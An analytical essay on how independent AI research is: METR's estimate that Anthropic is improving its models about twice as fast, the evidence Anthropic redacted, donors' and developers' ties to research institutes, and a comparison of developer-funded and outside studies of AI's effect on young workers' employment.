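METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn with a developer's cooperation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

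Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence was a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The 1.9 figure could also be too high because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow.

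METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If Anthropic is now making two years' worth of its earlier progress every year, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite this uncertainty, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

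Having outsiders weigh the evidence was useful because Anthropic's staff had a much more dramatic impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee can write code for ten experiments in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the results, or find that none of the ideas was any good.

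METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

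The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use that July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This criticism required information that was not in the public report.

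### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

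The explanation is plausible, because a list of what speeds up Anthropic's research would be valuable to its rivals. But outsiders cannot test it, because they would have to read a redacted paragraph to judge whether it was dangerous.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. These terms were better than those of an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, though it made no redactions. OpenAI has not publicly promised the outside economists it funds even the right to disclose redactions.

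Readers can therefore check METR's reasoning about the published benchmark scores, but not whether the redacted evidence supports the main estimate or the 80%. For that they have to trust METR's judgement, by METR's own account "much more than would be ideal". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised the same problem in September. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The science is so young that researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the risk, so they need to see one another's evidence.

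Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic hid a bad result. But readers still don't know the split, and a company that advertises its commitment to safety has an obvious interest in that figure.

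An AP story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and calls METR "an independent monitoring group".

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements, but the operational one is harder to meet because METR needs developers' models, data and permission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

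Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit of people they had lived with or dated.

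Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. A bank cannot expel its regulator, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. The social ties matter too because, as Miles Brundage said when he left OpenAI, it is hard to be impartial about people one sees every day. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, then received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

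METR's record suggests that it can still publish unwelcome findings. In a May 2026 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticised the staff survey behind it. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. The November estimate is weaker evidence of independence. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled supported his argument and made the company look formidable. The criticism of the August report did not help him in either way.

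### Donors who own part of the industry

Some donors who fund AI research have also invested in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt also invested. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is probably the largest in this field. Tallinn gives directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt gives through Schmidt Sciences.

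Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, names all three sources on its funding page. Coefficient Giving's listed grants add up to about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donors' listed amounts come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided roughly 96% of the listed total. That figure leaves out gifts below $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and Epoch's income from contracts. Even so, Epoch could hardly continue in its present form without Coefficient Giving.

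Coefficient Giving also has personal ties to developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Carlsmith also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

It is not obvious how these ties would bias research. An investor in Anthropic gains if the company prospers, yet many of the groups these donors support want stricter rules for it. David Sacks would say that Anthropic prospers through strict rules. A simpler explanation is that Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were worried about AI before Anthropic existed and backed both the company and the think tanks for that reason.

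That explanation makes corruption less likely, but it doesn't make bias less likely. Suppose 100 qualified researchers are evenly divided over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A worried donor funds 40 who think it could, and other sources fund 10 who think it could not. Policymakers who consult the 50 funded researchers will find that four out of five are worried, even though nobody changed their opinion to please the donor. The worried researchers may be right, but their large share of the funded group isn't evidence that they are.

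### RAND and the congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy staff across Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that covers the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics quoted in the article thought the fellows were steering lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the resulting rules, such as licences for advanced models, would favour OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the funder was directing the fellows' work.

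In December, Politico reported on RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological threats. RAND staff had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety information to the government. RAND defended giving technical advice to officials as part of its normal work. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he stepped down that December. Anthropic said he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy research.

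Some critics assume what they need to prove. Governments have asked RAND for advice since the 1940s, and officials who want to regulate AI have to consult somebody who understands it. The reporting requirement also burdened Anthropic and OpenAI more than smaller firms, most of which fell below its threshold. The stronger criticism is about disclosure. A senator who takes advice from a fellow should know who pays the fellow, and a reader of RAND's work on AI should know that its chief executive helps oversee an AI company.

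A grant can also be a small part of an institution's revenue but important to one of its programs. Fifteen million dollars is only a few percent of RAND's annual revenue, most of which comes from the US government, so Open Philanthropy could not have threatened the institution by withdrawing its money. But it was a large sum for RAND's work on AI, and losing it would have affected the researchers doing that work.

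Companies also pay for congressional staff. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s and is far better known than Horizon, which may be why its programme sounds more neutral. The companies had a more direct stake than Open Philanthropy in the laws the fellows worked on.

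### What institutes disclose

METR names many of its supporters but gives no amounts on its main page, so a reader cannot tell whether Schmidt Sciences provides 1% of its budget or 30%. Epoch lists the date and size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. It also names clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and the hedge fund Bridgewater, but not what they paid, and it may leave out contracts below $30,000.

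Epoch accepts this work partly to learn from organisations that make important decisions about AI. When choosing clients, it considers whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs", which is less binding than the right to publish that FAR.AI reserves. Epoch's page also mentions no cap on money from developers, whereas FAR.AI sets one.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark, in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated for more openness, and now promises to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement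 with industry.

The late disclosure did not prove that the score was wrong, and Epoch kept some problems from OpenAI so that it could check the score. But for those weeks, readers thought this was an outside test of OpenAI's model and did not know that OpenAI had paid for it.

Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that these investments will pay off in the futures where its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, but it means Epoch would gain if AI companies became more valuable, and investors read its forecasts. The sums are probably too small to tempt anyone. Many universities and foundations have similar holdings through index funds without disclosing them.

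### Small donors, endowments and public money

An institute that gets a tenth of its budget from each of ten donors can offend one of them and survive with modest cuts. This protection depends on the donors having different interests, because those who invested in the same company or read the same blogs may all object to the same paper. A list of donors can also look more varied than it is, since several pooled funds may distribute money from the same few people. AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, has no majority donor, which is a useful rule but doesn't prevent this kind of dependence.

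An institute funded by thousands of $50 donations is under less pressure from any one donor than an institute with a few large donors, and it is less likely to offend all of them at once. But most small donors cannot judge a technical report, and people tend to give when they are alarmed or angry, so the institute has reason to prefer frightening results. If it raised money by warning of mass unemployment, it would find it awkward to announce that employment was fine. It would also have to spend more of its income on fundraising than an institute with a few large donors.

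An endowment frees a think tank from having to please ongoing funders, but it is expensive. A think tank with a budget of $6.5 million a year, roughly what AVERI planned, would need about $160 million if it spent 4% of the endowment annually. Few donors will give that much to a young organisation with no record, and those who do can still choose its first director and write its mission. Nobody can easily correct an endowed institute that becomes lazy or eccentric. It also has a financial stake in the companies it studies unless it avoids investing in them, which is difficult when AI developers and chip makers make up such a large part of the stock market.

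Governments that fund research have no shares to protect, at least in principle, but they have other interests, such as attracting AI companies, defending a law they have just passed or getting an answer before an election. The European AI Office pays METR for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. An adviser who concluded that no method worked would be helping the office, but might not get another contract. A change of government can also end public funding, often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

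METR gets its money from foundations, individuals and governments, so no donor on its list can silence it as easily as Google could have hurt New America. But many of these donors presumably give because they think advanced AI may be dangerous. If METR found that the danger was slight, it might disappoint most of them at once.

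## Whether developers and outsiders reach different findings on AI and jobs

Developers and outside researchers have both studied whether AI is reducing employment, particularly among young workers. Three publications from outside the industry and four from inside it, all published between December 2025 and October 2026, allow a rough comparison. Five cover employment, unemployment or hiring. The other two, by Google and OpenAI, cover only how people use AI and how much time they think it saves.

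### Stanford, Yale and the Federal Reserve

The Stanford payroll study is the best-known evidence that young workers are losing out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% employment gap, up from 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The gap comes from weaker hiring, and young workers in exposed occupations did not leave their jobs more often than before.

The gap grew by four points in a year on a like-for-like basis, but the paper's headline figures suggest six. Earlier versions reported 13% and then 16%, using a model that controlled for whatever else was happening at each firm. The August 2026 revision instead leads with a plain comparison of more and less exposed occupations, which needs no modelling choices. However, the team also acknowledges that the estimates with firm controls had become more sensitive to how it prepared the data.

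Education is a bigger problem for the study. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After the team controlled for each occupation's share of graduates, the relative fall was 9 points and only weakly significant. In a second sample of firms, the same control reduced it from 19 points to 6, which was not significant.

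Neither estimate is clearly better. Controlling for education removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that universities teach, but it removes a distortion if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling and employers noticed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has studied the whole workforce. Its first report, written with Brookings researchers, found no "discernible disruption" since ChatGPT's launch. Fortune's *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (2025) explains that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun by 2021. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no link between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research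 Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research so far and called AI's effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". They see evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. The paper does not represent the Fed's official position.

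### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's study is the most similar to Stanford's. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) ranked occupations by how many of their tasks were ones that a language model could speed up and that people already used Claude for at work. They counted automated uses in full and uses in which Claude only assisted as half. They then used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs hardly appear in Claude's records, such as cooks and lifeguards.

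Anthropic's researchers found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022. But the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among older workers. According to TechInformed, the first version of the chart showing this swapped the two groups' labels, and Anthropic corrected it three days later.

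Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), disputed the Stanford study in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the think tank Economic Innovation Group. They analysed 238 million US job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025 and found that adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. This was more than six months before ChatGPT came out and just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates sharply. They concluded that interest rates were a more plausible cause of the decline than AI.

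Google's larger study, published in July 2026, is about how people use AI. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classified about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April. Alex Imas, the Chicago professor who had recently joined Google DeepMind, is a co-author. Strand told Axios (2026) that use was broad but "very shallow", with the average worker using AI for 21% of tasks and less than 10% of interactions seemingly aimed at automating non-routine mental work.

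OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 of its business customers for *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). The workers reported saving 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used OpenAI's products. LeadDev's *OpenAI report* (2025) attributes the work to OpenAI's economic research team, the same team WIRED wrote about that month.

| Study | Payer | Data and design | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
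| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Stanford lab with many donors, including Google | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month; more exposed against less exposed occupations | Young workers' employment in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be had it kept pace | Gap shrinks with education controls and in census data |
| Yale Budget Lab | Yale research centre | Household survey; AI use against jobs and the mix of occupations | No clear link | Too few young workers in the survey for a close look |
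| Carollo and colleagues | Federal Reserve | Review of existing research | "Small and somewhat mixed" effects | Depends on other people's estimates |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Anthropic | Household survey and Claude usage; most exposed quarter against unexposed workers | No clear rise in unemployment; 14% fall in young workers' job starts | The 14% is barely significant |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Google | 238 million job adverts, by exposure and date | Decline began before ChatGPT | Adverts are not jobs, and the data end in August 2025 |
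| Iscenko and colleagues | Google | 15 million AI interactions, matched to tasks | AI used for 21% of the average worker's tasks | No data on employment; little on business use |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Usage data and a survey of 9,000 workers at customer firms | 40 to 60 minutes saved per day of use | Workers estimated their own savings |

### The outsiders' own ties to developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which supported the payroll study, also takes money from the AI industry. The donors listed in its *Support* include Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as three funders linked to early investors in Anthropic: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list gives no amounts.

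The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its advisory group helps set the lab's long-term research agenda (*Advisory Group*). The group's co-chairs are Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ronnie Chatterji of OpenAI are members. Manyika also co-wrote ATLAS, and he is thanked for his comments in both the Stanford paper and the Google paper disputing it.

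The payroll company ADP, which supplied the data, belongs to the lab's affiliate programme. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Corporate Affiliate Program* sets the fee at $50,000 a year. Members who give more can ask that the extra money support a particular subject or professor, but the programme's director decides how to spend it. ADP may review the paper only to keep confidential information out of it. This is much narrower than the right to review that, in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, roughly halved trust. ADP doesn't build frontier models and has no obvious reason to prefer one answer about young workers.

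These ties do not all favor the same findings. Google funds a lab that published a finding Google's chief economist then disputed. A suspicious reader might suspect Anthropic's influence instead. The sociologist Casilli, in *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*, points out that the Stanford result fits Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs, and that the study uses Anthropic's data.

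However, the main Stanford result does not depend on those data. It uses the exposure ratings from OpenAI's *GPTs are GPTs*, as do Anthropic's study and Google's paper on job adverts. An error in the ratings could therefore distort the results of all three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of exposure, and young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%.

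Yale's researchers also have ties to the developers. Massenkoff and McCrory thank Martha Gimbel, a co-author of Yale's first report, for comments on earlier versions of Anthropic's study. Such exchanges are normal among economists and usually improve a paper, but they make inside and outside research less separate than the labels suggest. The Federal Reserve has the fewest ties of the three, since it pays its own staff, and Carollo and colleagues thank only people who work there.

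### Different data and different comparisons

Yale's and Stanford's findings may both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of Stanford's sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. If employment among these exposed young workers falls by 11%, total employment falls by at most 0.6% (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). A study of the whole workforce could easily miss a drop that small. The household survey Yale uses is also much smaller than ADP's records, which limits what it can show about narrow age groups, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes.

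The American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, shows little decline, which is harder to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with their payroll data for 2022 to 2024. Among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in the survey, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration, where relative employment in exposed occupations fell by 7 points in the payroll data and rose by 25 in the survey.

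Some of this difference probably comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP clients in the sample are also larger than the average employer, so young people may have found work at small firms that the sample misses. Either way, the same researchers, working for the same employers, got answers 11 points apart by changing only the dataset.

Findings also depend on which outcome is measured. Massenkoff and McCrory made unemployment their main measure because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one. But the survey records unemployed people under their last occupation, and a graduate looking for a first job has none. If accounting firms stopped hiring trainees, unemployment among accountants might not change. Massenkoff and McCrory also counted new jobs because of this problem.

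Their comparison group is also unusual. Before ChatGPT, workers in the exposed group earned 47% more than those in the unexposed group and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Early in the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in the unexposed group, because workers such as cooks could not work from home. Anything else that affects the two groups differently could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one. Stanford's less exposed group is broader and so less extreme, but it includes some people whose work AI may already be changing.

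### Interest rates or AI

The exchange between economists at Google and Stanford comes closest to a direct test of in-house research, because each side read and responded to the other's work.

Iscenko and Curto Millet made two good points about timing. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and they thought it implausible that firms across the country had tested a new chatbot, rebuilt their systems around it and cut hiring within about six months. OpenAI also did not offer a business version of ChatGPT until that August.

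They also pointed out that the youngest age group shrinks automatically when hiring stops. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds leave the 22–25 group and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups also lose their oldest members, but they gain as many from the group below. A general hiring freeze can therefore look as if it targets young workers.

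Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded part of this in their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. With firm controls, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that the earlier falls were probably due at least partly to other causes. But they disputed the role of interest rates. They found that occupations more exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates, based on estimates for each occupation. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI.

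The August revision of the Stanford study adds that controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the 18-point decline. The control is imperfect because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods. The rate rises of 2022 may have hurt software firms in ways the control does not capture.

Both sides are right about part of the timing. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed in the first months of the pandemic and have lost about 30 since. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, which supports Google's account of 2022. The other 17 came later, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked, which Google's explanation does not predict. Google's job-advert data end in August 2025, so they cannot show what happened next.

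Google's paper makes a sound criticism, which a reader would miss by dismissing the paper because of who paid for it. Its acknowledgements give some reason for caution, since they thank Ruth Porat and Kent Walker, two of Google's most senior executives, as well as the company's own academic advisers. But outside researchers have also found that exposed occupations were in trouble before ChatGPT, according to Brookings.

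Outsiders disagree with one another as much as they do with developers. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas linked AI exposure to falling employment, but only for younger workers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum (who later joined OpenAI's Exchange) and Emilie Vestergaard also found falling employment among young workers but did not attribute it to AI, Iscenko and Curto Millet report. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a Census Bureau paper in which early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trend may have started earlier. The Danish and American results may differ because employers in the two countries behave differently.

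### What chat records and time savings leave out

Pamela Mishkin told Tiku that chat records can miss a coming layoff. For example, a support worker might ask a chatbot to polish her replies to customers, which the developer's records would count as AI helping a person. Her employer could at the same time be testing an agent, built on the same developer's model, to answer the customers itself. Nothing in her conversations would reveal the test. If the employer then ended her contract and used the agent instead, the only change in the records would be a few fewer conversations.

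ATLAS would be especially likely to miss this. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports that ATLAS excludes the content of paid API use, where companies build such agents, as well as Google's office software and its main business product. The ATLAS authors warn that they measured behaviour, not productivity. Their figure of less than 10% therefore describes what people did in the products Google counted, and is poor evidence of how much work companies have automated.

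Outside researchers who use developers' usage data face the same problems. Casilli objects that a prompt does not reveal a person's job, as Anthropic's own researchers had warned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Claude data to find that employment fell for young workers in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but not where they use it for assistance. The decline where AI automates tasks also appears in later releases of the Economic Index, but the later results for assistance are mixed.

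The time savings OpenAI reports have a related weakness, because a workplace survey includes only people who still have jobs. If a firm dismissed ten of its fifty analysts, the other forty might truthfully report that AI saves them an hour a day, and the survey would not record the dismissals.

Time savings alone are also weak evidence about jobs. In an eight-hour day, 40 to 60 minutes is 8% to 12.5% of the work. A department of 100 people who all saved that much could do the same work with about 88 to 92. It could also keep everyone and produce more, or cut its prices, win customers and hire. The outcome depends on how much more people buy when the service gets cheaper or better, which the survey did not cover. The Decoder also notes that the savings apply only to days when people used the product. For someone who uses it three days in five, the average is 24 to 36 minutes per workday.

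The studies' dates also make the comparison harder. OpenAI published its survey a year ago, and Google collected its usage data in April. Workers have since gained access to much better agents, so a study that was accurate for its period may no longer describe what employers are doing.

### Whether the payer predicts the result

Among these studies, who funded the research does not predict what it found. Anthropic's economists found a slowdown in young people's hiring much like the one Stanford's found, while Google's economists blamed interest rates. Nearly everyone who looked for widespread job losses, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues, failed to find them. Anthropic would be unlikely to publish its 14% figure if all developers were bending their results towards reassurance. The figure supports its chief executive's warnings about entry-level jobs, but its flat unemployment figures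 do not.

Who funds a study seems to affect its question more than its findings. All three outside publications address employment. Two of the four developer publications instead cover how people use AI or how much time they save, and neither topic can show that someone lost a job to AI. An innocent reason is that developers have usage records and customers to survey, and outsiders mostly don't. Even so, developers can fill the public record with accurate studies that could never have found job losses.

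Headlines favour striking findings, which sometimes benefits developers. News outlets repeated Google's reassuring conclusion from ATLAS in their headlines, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) rounded up from 40 to 60 minutes. But academics also want attention. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which alludes to the birds miners kept because they died first, is a frightening title for a paper whose first finding is that there is no widespread job loss. In August, Brynjolfsson and colleagues began the title of their summary with "No Widespread Displacement". Brookings' commentary on Yale's first report had a reassuring title, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, but it rules out only an extreme outcome.

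These studies are too few to establish much about whether findings generally depend on who funds them. Of the five that deal with jobs, two of the three outside studies (Stanford's and the Fed's) and one of the two inside ones (Anthropic's) report some sign of an effect on young workers. If the funder made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this unfavourable to developers about 70% of the time. Even if all three outside studies had found an effect and both inside ones had not, the probability of that split by chance would be one in ten. There are also fewer than five independent studies if, as is presumably the case, the Fed's paper, which is a review, draws on some of the others. The published in-house studies could also be unrepresentative if developers release them selectively.

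### A fair test

A better test would give an inside team and an outside team the same data and the same analysis plan. A statistical agency could link payroll records to information on which firms buy AI tools, remove the names and hold the linked data. Before seeing any outcomes, the two teams would agree on the age group, the comparison group, the measure of exposure, the controls and how large a fall in employment would matter. Each team would then run the analysis separately.

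If the plan were detailed enough, both teams should get the same numbers, and if they didn't, a third party could read the code. Each team would then write its own title and summary without seeing the other's, and readers who did not know who wrote them would judge how worrying each one sounded. Since the numbers were identical, any difference would come from presentation.

Testing whether inside teams choose friendlier methods would require each team to write its own plan, because teams that follow a shared plan don't choose their methods. One pair of teams would not be enough. Adding a single defensible control halved the Stanford team's estimate, so two honest teams could easily end up 9 points apart. If such choices typically move an estimate by 5 points either way, reliably detecting a 5-point bias would take about 16 teams on each side, which is more than the number of frontier developers.

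The agency could learn more from fewer teams by planting a known result in the data. It could prepare several copies and remove a tenth of the young workers in exposed occupations from only some of them. A team that missed the planted losses, or found losses where there were none, would be wrong regardless of who paid it. But the inside teams would know that people were watching and might be more careful than usual.

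No one can currently run the full test because ADP's records are confidential. The firms in them are anonymous even to the Stanford team, so it cannot match them to firms that have bought AI. But Anthropic's and Yale's economists already use the same public household survey, so each group could publish its code and run the other's analysis without needing permission.
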